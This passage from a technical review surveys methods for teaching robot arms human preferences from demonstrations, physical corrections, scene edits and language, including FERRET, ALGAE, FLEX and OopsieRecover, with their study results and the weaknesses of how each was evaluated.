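Fifteen people then taught a real Franka arm. Five taught it to keep a cup near the table, five to stay away from the person teaching it, and five to scoop with a cup and pour at the goal. Each person used four methods and gave each one six inputs. For the unified method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Of the other three methods, one imitated demonstrations directly, one inferred a reward from them, and one, developed for Atari games, combined demonstrations with preferences.

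The unified method had significantly lower regret than all three other methods when the arm had to stay away from the person. On the other two tasks, it beat the reward-inference and Atari methods but was not significantly better than direct imitation. Participants thought it learned the task better than the others did, and they would rather use it again than the reward-inference or Atari methods. Those two methods took more than 15 minutes to teach and train, while the unified method took about ten, which may have affected participants' answers. Participants did not find the unified method significantly easier to give feedback to, and their ratings of whether they liked giving several kinds of feedback hardly differed between methods.

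None of the four methods used a list of features, so the only evidence that a flexible cost does better than an incomplete list comes from simulated people, whose feedback followed a reward the researchers had written.

### A flexible cost or a short list

A network that learns the whole cost has no feature list, so the robot never has to detect that a push was about a missing feature or stop to ask for a lesson. If someone wants hot coffee kept away from their chest, enough comparisons can teach the network that preference, provided the state includes where the person is sitting.

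However, the state also limits what the robot can learn, just as a feature list does. If the state doesn't record whether the cup has a lid, feedback can't teach the robot to treat open and closed cups differently. This failure would also be hard to detect, because a large network can usually fit some cost function to the feedback, so there would be no warning sign like a low β̂. Disagreement between the three networks is only a partial substitute. It can show that the robot needs more data, but all three networks have the same inputs and feedback, so they can all make the same mistake.

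A robot with a short feature list also learns from less human input, because a single push can improve the rest of its current movement. The unified method needed several complete attempts, and it did no better than the feature-based methods when the list was right. It also doesn't guarantee that the learned behaviour is safe near people. Mehta and Losey suggest that designers constrain the optimiser with limits on the arm's speed and where it may go.

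The choice between a short feature list and a flexible cost function depends on how well the designer can predict what people will want. For an arm that carries cups around the same kitchen every day, a short list with a confidence check makes sense, since most corrections will concern things the designer thought of. An arm on a factory floor that has to learn a new assembly job every week would probably need the flexible cost function. Giving the network the known features as extra inputs is a compromise, but the robot loses the confidence check that the short list made possible.

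### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A more flexible network doesn't make the evidence less ambiguous, because many other things still change when the arm moves away from a laptop. FERRET, a method from Ngui and colleagues, avoids this by having the robot replay the same trajectory while the person moves objects in the scene until the trajectory becomes acceptable. It learns features from these edits as well as from ordinary feature traces.

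Suppose a cup is next to the laptop, and a person wants to teach the robot to avoid only the laptop. Here is how the two kinds of lesson might change the robot's measurements, using invented numbers.

| Measurement | Person moves the arm | Person moves the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from hand to laptop | +30 cm | +30 cm |
| Distance from hand to cup | +25 cm | 0 |
| Length of path | +15 cm | 0 |
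| Height of elbow | −5 cm | 0 |

In the first lesson, the person might care about any of the four measurements. In the second, only the distance to the laptop has changed, so the cup, the path and the elbow can't explain the edit.

Moving the laptop away from the hand also moves it away from the cup, and perhaps closer to the edge of the table, so the edit identifies the object that matters but may not show which of its relations to other things matters. People also can't use an edit to teach the robot about its own speed or posture, because the edit doesn't change them. Ngui and colleagues therefore intend people to use both kinds of lesson.

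A scene edit might also show how much a feature matters. If someone stops moving the laptop as soon as the robot's path is acceptable, the laptop's final position shows where the remaining risk no longer justifies changing the path. FERRET doesn't use this information yet, and it learns the feature but not its weight.

### Two ways to describe a scene

FERL's network received the coordinates of the arm and the objects as one long list. Ngui and colleagues tried two other designs that work with any number of objects.

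The relational model describes each object separately. The description includes the position of the robot's hand relative to the object, the distance to the object's centre and to the edge of its footprint, the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is hot, fragile or open. It also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. One network gives every object a score g, and the model combines the scores as

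τ log Σ exp(g / τ)

where the sum runs over the objects and τ is 0.5. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores 0, the result is 2.01, so the object with the highest score determines nearly all of it. The model then makes this number positive and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left changes the model's description in the same way as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right. The model can therefore learn the same feature from either kind of lesson.

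The graph model leaves more for the network to learn. It represents the hand and each object's centre and corners as connected points. Each point has a list of numbers, which the network updates using the numbers of the points connected to it and their relative positions. The hand's final numbers determine the feature. Since objects are also connected to one another, this model can represent combinations such as an open cup next to a laptop, which the relational model can't.

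Ngui and colleagues built two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph uses two rounds of updates and keeps the full size of every distance, so large or distant objects can dominate. SoftGraph limits the effect of distance and uses one round. This makes it less likely to use a large object such as the table as a stand-in for absolute position, but it can only consider pairs of things.

### Three scenes

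The researchers tested the models and FERL on three features.

| Feature | Lessons that moved the arm | Lessons that moved an object |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop that stands alone | All models learned it, though Graph needed more traces | The relational model learned it, both graph models avoided too wide an area, and FERL learned only small patches above the laptop |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it | No model identified the laptop | The relational model came close to the correct feature, both graph models avoided too wide an area, and FERL failed |
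| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups, while both graph models had almost no error for the closed cup | Not tested |

The second scene gives the best support for editing the scene, because the relational model identified the laptop only when the laptop itself moved. The graph models' results show that better evidence is not enough. The relational model did better partly because its designers had already specified which relations to measure, such as the distance to an object's footprint. With FERRET, people therefore don't have to name the feature, but a designer still has to choose the relations and label every object's type and attributes by hand.

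All the lessons in the third scene moved the arm, so this scene tests the models more than the edits. The robot received ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup. Every state in a "no preference" trace should have the same value. Such traces might also help with rules that have a sharp boundary, like never crossing the edge of a table.

Ngui and colleagues ran each test on their own traces, with five random seeds. They measured how closely the learned features matched the correct ones, but did not test whether a robot using the learned features would move better. They have not run a user study, but plan one to see how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. The study could also show whether people change only what matters in the scene. Someone at a real table might push the laptop and the cup aside together,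 and the robot would again be unable to tell which one mattered.

### Asking a language model for the missing feature

Most adults could guess why somebody pushed a cup of coffee away from a laptop. Language models have learned many such associations from text, so a robot can use one to propose a feature and write code to compute it.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used a language model to identify missing features from demonstrations. Their method, ALGAE, gives the model the demonstrated trajectory and the best trajectory the robot can find with its current features, and asks which feature explains the difference. The robot adds that feature, learns new weights and compares the trajectories again. If they still differ too much, it asks for another feature.

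They tested ALGAE on a simulated JACO arm carrying coffee. The scores below are for new goal positions, on a scale from 0 (worst trajectory) to 1 (best).

| Missing feature | Cost learned from the raw state | Language model writes the whole reward | ALGAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Table | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Cup angle | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Closeness to a person | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

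The language model in the middle column was given only a description of the task and the scene. It did as well as ALGAE for closeness to a person, so the demonstration added nothing measurable in that case. ALGAE also had access to the correct features, which a robot in a home would not have. It compared the trajectories on those features to decide when to stop adding new ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could decide this instead.

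People can also say what is wrong. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to work out which known features a push and a spoken comment were about, but left creating new features to future work. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) creates them from typed corrections. Its method, FLEX, first asks a language model whether the current features cover what the person wrote. If they don't, the model proposes a new one and writes its code. FLEX's check for missing features has the same purpose as β̂, but it relies on the meaning of a sentence instead of the efficiency of a push.

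FLEX can then broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. It sets the feature weights from demonstrations. In simple navigation tasks where the robot only needed a new feature, FLEX and ALGAE both scored 1.00. When the robot also had to broaden one feature and remove another, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE scored 0.69.

Twelve people corrected a simulated arm using FLEX, ALGAE and a method that only removes features. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two for understanding what they meant. The researchers had told them which preferences to teach, all of them common, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX is less reliable for personal or unusual preferences, which the language model is unlikely to predict. It also doesn't account for how strongly a person feels, so "stay even further away from the laptop"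 adds nothing if the robot already has a laptop feature.

*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combined words with a physical correction and checked the proposed explanation against what the person did. The robot runs a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements and has no explicit cost. When the robot makes a mistake, a person takes over, shows it a better movement and describes the problem. A second model, which handles images and text, then writes a conditional cost, such as a penalty for tilting the mug that applies only while the robot is putting it down.

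The program tests this cost in two ways. The average penalty must be higher just before the person took over than during the correction, and the penalty must cross a threshold at least once before the takeover. If the cost fails either test, the model revises it. The second test is weak because the program sets the threshold to the lowest penalty measured just before a takeover while the condition applied, so almost any penalty that varied in that period will pass. The first test is stricter, but a penalty for being near the wrong object could pass it if the correction moved the arm away from both that object and the right one.

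During later attempts, the robot generates several possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. On three real tasks, it completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee machine, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections.

Bahety and colleagues also used a single correction to teach the robot to avoid the machine's steam handle, then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes. It recognised the danger and avoided a collision every time. Every trial involved a real danger, so the test did not measure how often the robot would react when nothing was wrong. The program never checks whether an existing cost already explains a new correction. The person decides that by labelling each correction with a type, and the program writes one cost for each type.
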